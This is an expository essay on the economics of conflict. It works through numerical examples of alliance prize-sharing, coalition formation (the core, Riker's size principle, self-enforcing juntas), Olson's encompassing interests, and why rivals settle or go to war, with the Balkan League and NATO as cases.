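In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders propose that allies divide the prize in proportion to what each put into winning it. An ally who contributes 60% of the arms gets 60% of the prize. This gives each ally a reason to contribute, because a free-rider gets nothing.

The rule alone does not make an alliance more profitable than fighting alone. In the worked example, an ally who gets a share in proportion to his arms faces the same choice as if he were fighting alone. Each player spends 20 and nets 10, so the three again waste 60. Boudreau and Sanders combine the rule with a second assumption, that allies can lower each other's costs. Their example is the war in Syria, where air support made ground attacks less costly, while troops on the ground found targets and anti-aircraft defences for the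 pilots.

Here is a simplified version of the combination, in which allying makes each ally's arms a fifth cheaper:

| Cost of the allies' arms | How they share the prize | Chance that the alliance wins | Each ally nets | C nets | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Equally | 33% | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Normal | By contribution | 67% | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| A fifth cheaper | Equally | 38% | 12.0 | 34.1 | 32 |
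| A fifth cheaper | By contribution | 77% | 13.3 | 4.8 | 59 |

Cheaper arms make the alliance profitable, and sharing the winnings by contribution adds a little more. Boudreau and Sanders are right that the two together give allies a reason to join forces. But the equal split is much better for the three players as a group, because the free-riding it encourages limits the fighting, although it also hurts the allies. With cheaper arms, moving from the equal split to sharing by contribution gains each ally 1.3, while C loses 29.3 and waste nearly doubles.

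Experiments support the claim about incentives. Sheremeta's review *Behavior in Group Contests* (2015) found three studies that directly compared equal sharing with sharing by contribution, and in all three people contributed more when they shared by contribution. In one of them, by Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy, a group of three competed with a group of five. The larger group won more often under both rules, although theory predicts that the smaller group would spend more in total under equal sharing, because people in the larger group have more reason to free-ride. People generally free-ride less than the theory predicts, so real alliances probably win more often than the one in the example. Winning more often doesn't make their members better off, because they also spend more.

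Sheremeta points out that anything that improves cooperation within groups automatically intensifies competition between them. When groups could punish their free-riders, for example, spending rose to as much as nine times the predicted level. Whether that is bad depends on what the effort produces. Competition was useful in a field experiment in an orange grove, where people picked 35% more fruit when their group competed with another for a bonus.

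Sharing by contribution can also be very hard or even impossible to enforce when nobody can easily observe effort, as Ke (2013) notes in *Fight Alone or Together?*. Allies may also disagree about what counts as a contribution, such as whether soldiers who guarded a quiet border did as much as those who stormed a fortress. Even if they agree, the stronger ally can ignore the agreement once the enemy has gone. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that an international organisation or a friendly superpower could enforce it, or that the allies might keep to it because they want to remain allies.

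They also point to NATO, whose richer members spent a larger share of their national income on defence in the early 1960s. This suggests that smaller members were free-riding on the American nuclear deterrent. From 1967, NATO relied more on conventional forces that worked together, and richer members no longer spent a larger share. Each member's share of the spending also came to match its share of the benefits fairly closely, as measured by income, population and exposed borders. In the 2000s, these shares stopped matching and signs of free-riding returned.

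This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. NATO was deterring an attack, so it had no captured prize to divide. The members' forces became more complementary in the same years as the burdens came to match the benefits, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. When the United States spends more on its military for reasons of its own, as it did after the September 2001 attacks, its allies look more like free-riders even if their own behavior hasn't changed.

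Ke tested a different explanation, that people may dislike being alone against a group, in an experiment with 216 students. Sharing the prize by contribution gives allies the same incentives as fighting alone, so any difference in behaviour must come from something other than money. Lone players facing a pair were more likely to give up or to spend much less than players in a three-way contest. Allies who shared the prize by contribution also spent less, which left them better off because people in these contests usually spend too much. The effect disappeared when two pairs faced each other, so it can't explain why countries join alliances against other alliances.

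### The Balkan League

In 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed an alliance against the Ottoman Empire, which still ruled Macedonia, Albania and Thrace. None of them could expect to defeat it alone. They went to war in October, and in the Treaty of London in May 1913 the Ottomans gave up nearly all their European territory. A month later, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

The allies had agreed on only part of the division. A secret annex to the treaty between Serbia and Bulgaria promised Bulgaria a large part of Macedonia and left the Russian tsar to decide who would get another part. Bulgaria and Greece had not agreed on any division. The territory available to the allies then shrank when Austria-Hungary and Italy insisted on an independent Albania, so Serbia had to give up the Adriatic coast that its troops had reached. Serbia demanded compensation in Macedonia, where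 its army already held land promised to Bulgaria.

Both sides based their claims on what they had contributed. Serbia pointed out that it had sent troops to help Bulgaria besiege Adrianople, which the treaty did not require. Bulgaria replied that its own army had done the heaviest fighting. The tsar's arbitration never took place, and Greece and Serbia formed a new alliance against Bulgaria.

Bulgaria's attack failed, and Romania and the Ottoman Empire then joined the war against it. Serbia and Greece took most of Macedonia. By fighting each other, the allies also let the Ottomans, whom they had just defeated, take back Adrianople, which had been part of the spoils.

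The allies' written agreement on shares failed. It didn't cover the whole prize or include terms for what to do if the prize shrank, and nobody enforced it. Their argument over contributions also resembles the laboratory result that the ally who had spent more was more likely to reject an equal split.

In other ways the League doesn't fit the model. In the model, allies who expect to fall out hold back against the common enemy, but the League's members fought hard and won quickly. One reason may be that an army kept the land it occupied, at least until someone drove it out. Greek troops hurried to Salonica, which Bulgaria also wanted, and entered it just before the Bulgarians arrived. In the model, the soldiers that A sends against C give A no advantage over B later. When they do give A an advantage, expecting a second fight can make allies fight harder in the first.

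Serbia and Greece also gained from the alliance, since they came out of the two wars with far more territory than before. But the land had only changed hands, while many thousands of soldiers died and armies burnt villages and drove civilians from their homes.

The League also can't show how often victorious allies turn on each other, because people remember it for falling apart. Britain and the United States defeated Germany together in 1945 and did not go to war over the spoils. Even a complete list of alliances would not show why they break up, because governments choose allies partly based on whom they expect to quarrel with. Ke and colleagues give this as a reason for using experiments, in which the rules determine who is allied with whom.

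## Who is let into a coalition

Groups have a reason to keep people out when they are dividing something and to let them in when they are producing something. For example, a fifth lord who joins four others in looting a province takes a share of the loot, but if he joins them in building a dyke, he brings more workers.

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve for their members, makes this more precise. A *coalition* is any group of players who act together, whether they fight, vote or work. The *core* is the set of ways to divide the group's gains so that no subgroup could do better by leaving. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) traces the idea to Edgeworth, who called such divisions "final settlements" in 1881. Gillies reinvented it for game theory in 1959.

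### Three voters and a prize of 1

Three players, A, B and C, have a prize of 1 to share, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. Suppose they start with a third each. A and B can do better by voting themselves half each and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, which makes both of them better off. Now A has nothing, so A offers C half, and C accepts.

This can go on forever, because two of the three players can overturn any division. Each pair can vote itself the whole prize of 1, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least 1. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to share. The core, which is the set of stable divisions, is therefore empty, and Serrano reads this as a sign of strong instability. Real majorities often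 last for years, so something the game leaves out must hold them together, such as trust or a rule against reopening a vote.

Giving someone a veto also produces stability. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider games in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing, and state that the core is empty exactly when nobody has a veto. In their example, four parties divide $100 million and need 80% of the votes. The smallest coalitions that reach 80% are A, B and C, or A, B and D, so A and B each have a veto. They can divide the money between themselves in any way, and no coalition can overturn the result. They need the votes of either C or D but don't have to pay for them, because C and D can replace each other.

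### The smallest coalition that can win

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that winning coalitions shrink to the smallest size that still wins. His *size principle* applies to zero-sum games in which players are rational, have perfect information and can pay each other for support. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, he also gave a version for real politics, in which people build coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win.

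Suppose five landowners hold 12 units of land each, and any three can vote to confiscate the land of the others. If three act together, they take 24 units and gain 8 each. If they let in a fourth, they can take only the fifth landowner's 12 units, so the four gain 3 each. If all five join, there is nobody to take from. Adding the fourth member therefore reduces the gain of each of the first three by 5 units, partly because he takes a share and partly because they can no longer take his land.

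Riker's proof has a gap. Robert Butterworth's *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* gives counter-examples and proposes a weaker principle, which limits how many players can gain but allows the winning coalition to include others who don't. For instance, a landowner who is about to lose his 12 units could hand them over in exchange for joining. The coalition would then have four members, and the other three would still gain 8 each. Hardin (1976) concluded in *Hollow Victory* that the size principle holds only for a very restricted class of games.

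The evidence is mixed too. Michael Leiserson found in 1968 that the size principle fitted the way factions in Japan's Liberal Democratic Party formed coalitions. *Coalition Formation Theories Revisited* (2006) used data from nine countries to test the idea that parties form the coalitions that give them the most voting power. This idea predicted coalitions less well than either the size principle or the theory that parties join with their ideological neighbours and keep the coalition's range of views as narrow as possible. Predicting better than one rival theory doesn't show that the size principle is usually right, and the success of the ideological theory suggests that parties care about more than dividing up offices.

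David Koehler argued that the principle explains voting in the US House of Representatives. But Hardin found that votes there overwhelmingly violate it, and he inferred that the House does not generally play the kind of game that Riker's proof requires. One possible reason is that many laws benefit more people than a bare majority, so their supporters have no reason to turn away votes. Party leaders may also recruit extra votes in case some of their members rebel, and a politician may want to be on the winning side. A large majority is therefore only weak evidence that a law creates a surplus.

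### When each newcomer adds more

Now suppose three players produce something together. One player alone makes 1, two make 3 and all three make 6. If the three split the 6 equally, each gets 2. Nobody wants to leave alone, because that would bring in only 1. No pair wants to leave either, because a pair gets 4 under the equal split and could make only 3 by itself. So the equal split is in the core.

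Many unequal splits are also in the core, which includes any division that gives each player at least 1 and at most 3. A split of 3, 2 and 1 is stable, but under a split of 4, 1 and 1, the two players who get 1 would do better to leave and make 3 together. The players can still disagree about their shares without excluding anyone.

The first player to join adds 1 to the total, the second adds 2 and the third adds 3. Game theorists call a game *convex* if players add at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one, and Moldovanu and Winter describe this as increasing returns to cooperation. Lloyd Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) proved that such games have a large core. In the majority game, by contrast, the second player to join adds the whole prize, and the first and third add nothing.

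Shapley had earlier proposed paying each player the average of what that player adds, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. In the production game, this average, called the *Shapley value*, is 2 for each player. Andreescu and Šunić (2007), in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*, proved that if players in a convex game are paid their Shapley values, none of them prefers a smaller coalition to the coalition of all. In the majority game, the Shapley value gives each player a third, a split that any two players would vote down.

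Producers don't always welcome newcomers, however. Suppose two players make 3 together and a third adds only 1.2, for a total of 4.2. An equal split gives each player 1.4, but the first two would get 1.5 each without the third. No other division is stable either, because the three would have to make at least 4.5 for every pair to get the 3 it could make on its own. The third player still adds more to the group than the 1 he makes alone, so if the first two could commit to staying together, they could hire him for 1.1 and keep 1.55 each. Without that commitment, he could keep 1.3 and offer one of them 1.7 to leave with him.

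Wide membership also doesn't prove that a group creates a surplus. Sellers who fix prices want every seller in their cartel, since anyone outside it can undercut them, but much of their gain comes from their customers. The core takes no account of outsiders like these customers.

### Coalitions that can expel their members

Models of coalitions often assume that members keep their agreements. For example, *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) treats a coalition as a single player once its members have signed, and they cannot renegotiate the division. According to the paper, allowing renegotiation would probably change its results about whether a coalition of all players forms.

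*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, working paper 2006, revised and published 2008) studies politics without binding promises. In a simple version of the model, each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the power in a coalition can expel the rest. The remaining players share a fixed prize in proportion to their power, and expelled players get nothing and can't return. So each player wants to be in a small coalition, as long as it won't expel them later.

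A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no majority inside it could expel the others and then be safe from further expulsions. To find out which coalitions are self-enforcing, one starts with the smallest:

1. A player alone is safe, because nobody is left to expel him.
2. A pair is not safe unless the two are exactly equal, because the stronger has more than half of their power and can expel the weaker.
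3. Three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe. The total is 12, so none of them has a majority alone. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so he refuses to help.

If a fourth player with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three have 12 of it. That is enough to expel the newcomer, and they do so because they know they will be safe with each other afterwards. The newcomer can't prevent this by offering one or two of them a better deal, because he would have more than half of the power in the new coalition and they would expect him to expel them.

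If the fourth player has a power of only 2, the players with 3 and 4 let him in and exclude the player with 5. The players with 2, 3 and 4 have 9 of the total of 14, and none of them has more than half of the 9, so each of them is safe. They would also be safe in some other groups of three, but this group has the least total power, so it gives each of them the largest share. A player can therefore be excluded for being strong, unless he is strong enough to rule alone.

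By the same reasoning, a council of four nearly equal members shrinks to three, because three of them can expel the fourth and then be safe. A council of seven is safe because any majority in it would have four, five or six members, and a group of that size would break up again. But a shift in power can quickly make a safe group unsafe. If the strongest player in the original three grows from 5 to 8, he has more than half of the new total of 15 and can expel the other two.

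Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus fit this pattern. They dominated Roman politics together for several years, until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and by 49 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war. But the two men had other reasons to fall out, and one case can't show how often pairs break up.

The prize in this model stays the same however many players are expelled. If the players produce the prize themselves, a strong player may want to keep the others. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest player can expel the other two. If the prize is always 1, expelling them raises his share from 0.53 to 1. But if one player alone produces 1 and three together produce 6, as in the production game, he gets 3.2 by keeping them and only 1 by expelling them. He may still use his power to demand more than 3.2.

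### A stake in the whole

The economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to lobbies, unions and governments in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He asked how much of the damage a group does to the economy falls on the group itself. A group has an *encompassing interest* in a society if it receives a large part of the society's income and so bears a large part of any loss.

Suppose a group earns a share s of all income. It wins a transfer of T, for instance through a tariff or a tax loophole, and total income falls by L as a result. The group bears sL of that loss, so it gains as long as

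T > sL, or L < T/s

A group that earns 1% of society's income gains from a transfer to itself even if society loses nearly 100 times the amount transferred. For example, if the group wins 1 million and society loses 90 million, the group's share of the loss is 0.9 million, so it comes out 0.1 million ahead. A group that earns half of all income would not seek this transfer, because it would bear 45 million of the loss. The larger group gains only if society loses less than twice the amount transferred.

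In *Why both the right and the left have failed*, a Resources article based on the book, Olson compared narrow interest groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who "destroy more than they carry away". *How rich countries die*, Greenspun's (2009) summary of the book, gives the example of a union that represents only a tenth of a company's workers. It can push its members' pay to two or three times the market level without bankrupting the company by itself. A union of all the workers has more reason to hold back, because its members lose their jobs if the company fails.

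Greenspun also mentions that each of the 435 districts in the US House pays only 1/435 of the cost of a local project. So a district gains from a project that costs 100 and is worth just 10 to it, because it pays only 0.23. But if a bare majority of 218 districts each pursue this narrow interest and get such a project, every district pays about 50, and even those with projects lose 40.

Olson's encyclopaedia entry *collective action* (2008) points out that most consumers, taxpayers and poor people have no organised group to defend them, because each would rather free-ride. Organised groups usually have some way to reward members or punish people who stay out. People who would like to enter a profession that restricts entry almost never do.

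Olson (1993) extended the argument to rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He writes that he got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also suppressed roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, but one who stays and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. He will also pay for public goods if they raise his tax revenue enough. If he collects a third of any rise in income, he spends until the last dollar he spends raises income by three dollars.

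A ruling majority has a larger stake than an autocrat, because its members also earn income in the market. Suppose a country's income is 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers it by 1. The rulers keep all the revenue and choose the tax rate that gives them the most:

| Share of market income that the rulers earn | Tax rate they choose | Country's income | Rulers' income without the tax | Rulers' income with the tax |
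|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (an autocrat) | 50% | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 20 | 31 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 | 40 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers depend on how strongly taxes discourage work, but the pattern matches Olson's claim that a majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat takes for himself. The autocrat's stake also depends on how long he expects to rule. If he expects to lose power soon, he gains more by seizing people's property than by taxing what it earns.

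*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* argues that leaders who depend on a small group to stay in power reward it with private benefits, while those who need a large group put more effort into policies that benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend and can either divide it among his supporters or build a sewer worth 2 to each of the city's 1,000 people. Ten supporters would prefer the cash, which gives them 10 each. A hundred supporters would get only 1 each in cash, so they would prefer the sewer, which also benefits the other 900 people.

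But an encompassing interest gives a group reason to protect only the income it shares in. A king who looks after his own farmers may still send them to loot the neighbours. Olson thought the harm autocrats do to society came mostly from their desire for military power, prestige and larger domains.

### Olson's evidence and his critics

Olson used the theory to explain why some countries grow faster than others. Groups take a long time to organise but rarely disband, so stable countries accumulate lobbies. He attributed the fast growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945 to dictatorship and occupation, which had destroyed the old interest groups. Some of the groups that replaced them were also relatively encompassing. Britain, with its long history of stability and freedom from invasion, had the slowest growth of the developed democracies. He gave the same explanation for the decline of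 older industrial states in the American north.

Iain McLean wrote in Prospect's *Good government* (1998) that these claims were controversial. Countries with ruined factories and skilled workers might grow quickly for a while whatever happened to their lobbies. Sweden is also a difficulty because it prospered despite powerful interest groups. Econlib, an online economics library, reports Olson's reply that Sweden's organisations were encompassing. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can explain any fast-growing country with strong lobbies this way unless they measure how encompassing its organisations are before they look at its growth. Olson accepted in the book that no single cause can explain economic history.

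## What leads rivals to settle and produce instead of fighting

A group that earns a large part of a country's income has a reason not to damage the economy. Two rival lords who share no income can also have a reason for restraint, because fighting harms them both. They have more to divide if they agree on who gets what before any fighting starts. A *settlement* is an agreed division made while each side could still fight.

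In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side first decides how much to arm, and then the two negotiate a settlement. Either side can start a war on its own, so neither accepts a settlement worth less than it expects to get by fighting. Each side uses its army to enforce the deal, so they don't need a court.

### What a war would destroy

Suppose the lords in the guns-and-butter model again have 100 units of labour each, m is 1, and a war would burn half of the harvest.

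| What the lords expect | Each puts into arms | Total harvest | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 100, of which 50 burns | 25 |
| A settlement that divides the harvest by strength | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A settlement that splits the gain from peace equally | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 |
| Peace without arms | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Dividing the harvest by strength keeps it from burning but leaves arming at its wartime level. Under the other kind of settlement, each lord first gets what he could expect from a war, and then the two split equally what peace has saved. If φ is the fraction of the harvest that would survive a war and p is a lord's chance of winning, his share is

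φp + (1 − φ)/2

A lord with twice his neighbour's arms would win a war two times out of three. If war would burn half of the harvest, this formula gives him only 58% of the harvest. Extra soldiers earn him less, so he keeps more people farming.

Under this rule, the lords arm less when a war would destroy more. Each puts 47 units into arms and gets 53 if war would burn a tenth of the harvest, but puts only 9 into arms and gets 91 if it would burn nine tenths. More destructive weapons could therefore make peace more productive, but the model leaves out wars that start by accident.

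The lords still don't disarm completely. If neither had any soldiers, one of them could hire a few and be sure of winning a war. By the formula, he could demand 75% of the harvest, or 150 units instead of 100. His neighbour would probably give in, since a war would leave him with nothing. But if both lords expected everyone to insist on equal shares regardless of arms, hiring soldiers would gain him nothing. He could attack and win, but half the harvest would burn, leaving him with the 100 units he already had.

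The two sides' norms for dividing things therefore affect how much they arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe how Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) compared three bargaining rules in a model where land and labour complement each other. The two sides armed less under rules that gave less weight to what each could get by fighting, and their relative bargaining positions stayed the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against threats can make both sides richer even without a higher authority, though they don't expect such norms to replace arms entirely.

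Arming for deterrence can also lead to more arming. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that can agree to limit their arms, but only as long as neither would rather attack. Paying for the arms that deter an attack makes peace worth less to a state. It then has less to lose from a war, so its rival needs more arms to deter it.

### Risk and lopsided outcomes

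So far, the lords have cared only about their average income. Most people would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. Suppose a lord values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth only twice as much to him. An even chance of 100 or nothing is then worth half of √100, or 5, the same as a certain 25. If both lords value income this way and each has an even chance of winning, both prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to a war, even one that destroys nothing.

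Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect political and military leaders to be cautious in the same way. But they knew of no formal study of risk aversion in more complicated settings, such as when the two sides also disagree about the odds. Leaders may be less cautious than their people if they would get most of the winnings and bear few of the losses.

War can also reduce output by leaving the loser's workers without land. Suppose the lords dispute 100 units of land, each has 100 workers left after arming, and each lord's output is the square root of the product of his land and workers. If one lord wins all the land, he produces √(100 × 100) = 100 and the loser produces nothing. If they split the land equally, each produces √(50 × 100), or about 71, for a total of about 141. Settling therefore adds about 41 units of output, even though the war in this example would have destroyed nothing.

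That gain arises only if the loser's workers can't farm the winner's land. If all 200 workers could farm it, they would produce the same 141. Garfinkel and Skaperdas have in mind a war whose refugees crowd onto the loser's remaining territory, while the winner has more land than his own people can use.

### How a longer future can help or hurt

Political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that people who would cheat each other in a single meeting may cooperate if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose, for example, that the two lords are unarmed and each harvests 100 a year. If one armed a few men and seized his neighbour's harvest, he would have 200 this year. But the neighbour would arm next year, and from then on each would get only 50.

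Let c be the chance, each year, that there will be another year. On average, keeping the peace is worth 100/(1 − c) and attacking is worth 200 + 50c/(1 − c). Peace is at least as good as attacking when c is 2/3 or more. If c is 0.5, a lord expects 200 from peace and 250 from attacking, but if c is 0.9, he expects 1,000 from peace and 650 from attacking.

This works only if the victim survives to retaliate. If victory permanently removes the rival, a longer future can make war more attractive, because the winner never has to arm against him again.

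Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with a two-period model. Suppose two equal rivals dispute an income of 200 in each period. They can settle in the first period and split the gain from peace equally, but they can't make a binding agreement about later arms. If they fight, the war destroys the same share of income in each period. The loser is eliminated, so the winner takes all the remaining income from both periods.

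Suppose m is 1, a war would destroy a tenth of the income, and the rivals care as much about the second period as about the first. Both have already paid for their first-period arms, so that spending doesn't affect the choice. If they settle, each gets 100 in the first period and 55 in the second, after spending 45 on new arms, for a total of 155. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting 180 in each period, for an expected total of 180, so both prefer to fight.

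Write L for the weight the rivals give to the second period, where L = 1 means that they care about both periods equally. Fighting pays if the fraction that survives the war is greater than

(1 + L) / (1 + L + Lm/2)

When m is 1, this threshold is 0.91 if L is 0.25 and 0.80 if L is 1. Rivals who care little about the future therefore fight only if war destroys less than about 9% of the income, while those who weigh both periods equally fight if it destroys less than 20%. Rivals are more reluctant to fight when luck plays a larger part. If m is 0.5 and L is 1, the threshold rises to 0.89, so they fight only if war destroys less than about 11%.

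In these cases, the rivals save more on arms by going to war than the war destroys, so their combined income rises. But the model counts defeat only as a loss of income. If losing means death, or if the war kills people whose interests the rivals ignore, war may leave people worse off overall even when both sides think the gamble worthwhile.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the idea with 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs competed for 100 points a round, and each student paid 30 points for arms. Each student chose once, at the start, to "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each got 20 points in every round after paying for arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. In every later round, the winner got all 100 points without paying for arms, and the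 loser got nothing.

So a fight reduced the pair's combined payoff by 30 points once and increased it by 60 in each later round. A player who cared only about the average payoff should fight if the chance of another round was above 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs who settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
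| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more often when the game was likely to continue, though the difference between continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 was too small to count as evidence. In one-round games, about three quarters of the choices were peaceful, but almost half of the pairs fought because either player could start a fight alone.

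McBride and Skaperdas took these chances of continuing from an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005), which had the opposite result: subjects cooperated more when another round was more likely. Dal Bó's subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. They could punish a cheat in the next round, whereas a defeated player in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment could do nothing. McBride and Skaperdas also fixed the level of arms, so players could not slowly build enough trust to disarm.

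When players in the model choose their own arms, they also arm more if the future is likely to last longer, because victory is worth more. If a war destroys half of one year's income, raising the chance of another year from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their arming. Such results assume that a war does the same damage however heavily the two sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict* questions this assumption. If larger arsenals do more damage, as seems likely, the two sides are more likely to cooperate.

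The same reasoning may explain some lawsuits. According to *Why Go to Court?* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai 2014), going to trial can be rational even when both sides know everything relevant and the trial is costly and risky. A verdict may end a dispute that a private settlement would leave open, and so save both sides the cost of guarding their claims for years.

### Why rivals miss a deal that both would prefer

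Rivals who would both gain from settling sometimes fight anyway. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) builds on political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation. Even rational rivals may fail to agree because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because they can't bind themselves to keep the agreement.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over 100 units of land. A would lose the equivalent of 10 units from the fighting itself. B would lose either 5 or 40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes B a final offer. B accepts any offer at least as good as war, which is worth 45 units to him if his loss would be 5 and 10 units if it would be 40.

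If A offers 45, B always accepts and A keeps 55. If A offers 10, half the time B accepts and A keeps 90, and half the time B refuses and they fight a war worth 40 to A. The low offer is worth 65 to A on average, so A makes it despite a 50% risk of war.

A mediator could prevent this war by proposing an equal split, which everyone prefers to fighting. Baliga and Sjöström explain that such a compromise always exists if both sides know the balance of power and are unsure only about how much the other side dislikes fighting. The compromise divides the land in proportion to military strength. But A would rather make the offer himself, because he would then get 65 on average instead of 50.

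War is harder to prevent when each side knows its own strength but not its rival's. Suppose two sides are contesting 100 units of land, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side always beats a weak one, equally strong sides have even odds, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A strong side then expects to win 75% of the time, so it will settle only for an average of at least 65 units.

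No negotiation can guarantee peace here. If one did, a weak side could safely claim to be strong and get the same 65 on average. The two sides would then need 130 units between them, but there are only 100. A strong side can get more than a weak one only if claiming to be strong carries some risk of war, which makes bluffing dangerous. If fighting took at least 25 units from each side, however, even a strong side would accept an equal split, so here too a more destructive war makes a settlement easier.

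McBride and Skaperdas doubt that private information explains long wars. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, they note, and by then both sides should have learned a lot about each other's strength. They suggest that some wars continue because each side hopes for a lasting advantage. The evidence for this is indirect, and they offer the explanation as an addition to private information, which may still explain why many wars begin.

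Rivals who can't commit to a deal can end up at war even when neither has secrets. Suppose A and B dispute an income of 100 a year for ten years. A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing, and from next year A's chance falls to 30%. A war costs each side 50, and the winner takes all the income from then on. If A fights now, it expects to gain 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750.

Both would be better off if A received 80% of the income every year, because A would get 800 and B would get 200 instead of the 150 he expects from war. But once B is stronger, he has no reason to keep giving A 80%. Next year, fighting would be worth 0.7 × 900 − 50 = 580 to B, so he won't let A have more than 320 of the remaining 900. Even if B gives A the whole 100 this year, A gets at most 420 by keeping the peace, so A attacks.

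This argument assumes that B can't pay A more than this year's income at once. If B could borrow against his future income, he might be able to buy peace. McBride and Skaperdas point out that their own explanation for war doesn't require a limit on such payments or a side in decline.

Payments can lead to further demands if they make the recipient stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and found that they came back for more. A government that expects this may prefer to fight at once. But if power grows gradually with wealth and the recipient can keep short-term promises, a series of small payments may still preserve the peace.

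When striking first gives an advantage, peace depends on trust. Suppose two neighbours each get 50 from peace. War costs each of them 25, and the winner takes the full 100. A side that attacks first wins 70% of the time, and the odds are even if both attack at once. Attacking a peaceful neighbour yields an average of 70 − 25 = 45, which is less than the 50 from peace, so a side that trusts its neighbour stays peaceful. But if the neighbour attacks, a side that waited gets an average of 5, while one that also attacked gets 25. So a side does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its neighbour will. The neighbour can reason the same way, so both may attack out of fear even though both prefer peace.

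Sometimes the stakes seem impossible to divide, as with a holy site that both sides claim entirely. Fearon argued that rivals can often get around this by linking several issues or adding a payment. In 238 BC, Carthage avoided a war with Rome by giving up Sardinia and paying 1,200 talents. A payment won't help if either side would see any compromise as a betrayal.

### Trade in what the rivals are fighting over

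*Guns, Butter, and Openness* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2001) shows that trade can make countries arm more when they sell the resource they dispute. Many economists expect trade to make countries more peaceful, because war would interrupt it.

In a simple version of their model, two countries each have 100 workers and dispute an oilfield that produces 100 barrels. A worker can produce one unit of food or become a soldier. The countries divide the oil according to their arms, with m at 1, and each country's welfare is the square root of the product of its oil and food. Each can then trade on a world market too large for either to affect its prices.

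| Price of a barrel | Soldiers in each country | Each country's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 33 | 57.7 |
| 1 unit of food | 25 | 62.5 |
| 2 units of food | 50 | 53.0 |
| 4 units of food | 100 | 50.0 |
| 6 units of food | 100 | 61.2 |

Without trade, a country that turns farmers into soldiers soon has plenty of oil and little food, so another barrel isn't worth much to it. At the levels in the first row, a barrel is worth about 1.3 units of food. With trade at a world price of 2 units of food per barrel, an extra barrel is worth 2 units however few farmers are left, so each country arms more. The loss from the extra soldiers exceeds the ordinary gain from trade.

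If oil is cheap on the world market, trade has the opposite effect. The countries would rather grow food and buy oil than fight for it, so they gain from trade and also arm less. At very high oil prices, both countries have already made every worker a soldier and can't arm further. Above about 5.3 units of food per barrel, each barrel buys so much food that they are better off than without trade.

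In *Trade and Insecure Resources* (2013), Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos reach a similar result in a larger model, where the losses from extra arming can exceed the gains from trade. Free trade is still always an equilibrium, so neither country would gain if it alone closed its borders to trade. In a later paper, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that openness reduces the losses from these conflicts for countries that import goods made with the disputed resource, but intensifies the conflicts for countries that export them.

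The countries in the table trade with the rest of the world, but trade between rivals can have a different effect. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, find that trade between two adversaries gives each less reason to arm, for any given level of the other's arms. If the two start with a similar mix of resources, more trade reduces what they waste on conflict. Whether trade calms a dispute therefore depends on who buys the disputed resource and at what price.

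Insecurity can also prevent trade. Suppose each lord can grow either grain, which the other may seize, or a poorer crop that nobody can steal. In a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas with m at 1, lords who grow grain for exchange put half their labour into arms and get 50 each. If the poorer crop is worth 60% as much as grain, they grow that instead, need no soldiers and get 60 each. They have no conflict, but with secure property they would have grown grain and got 100 each.

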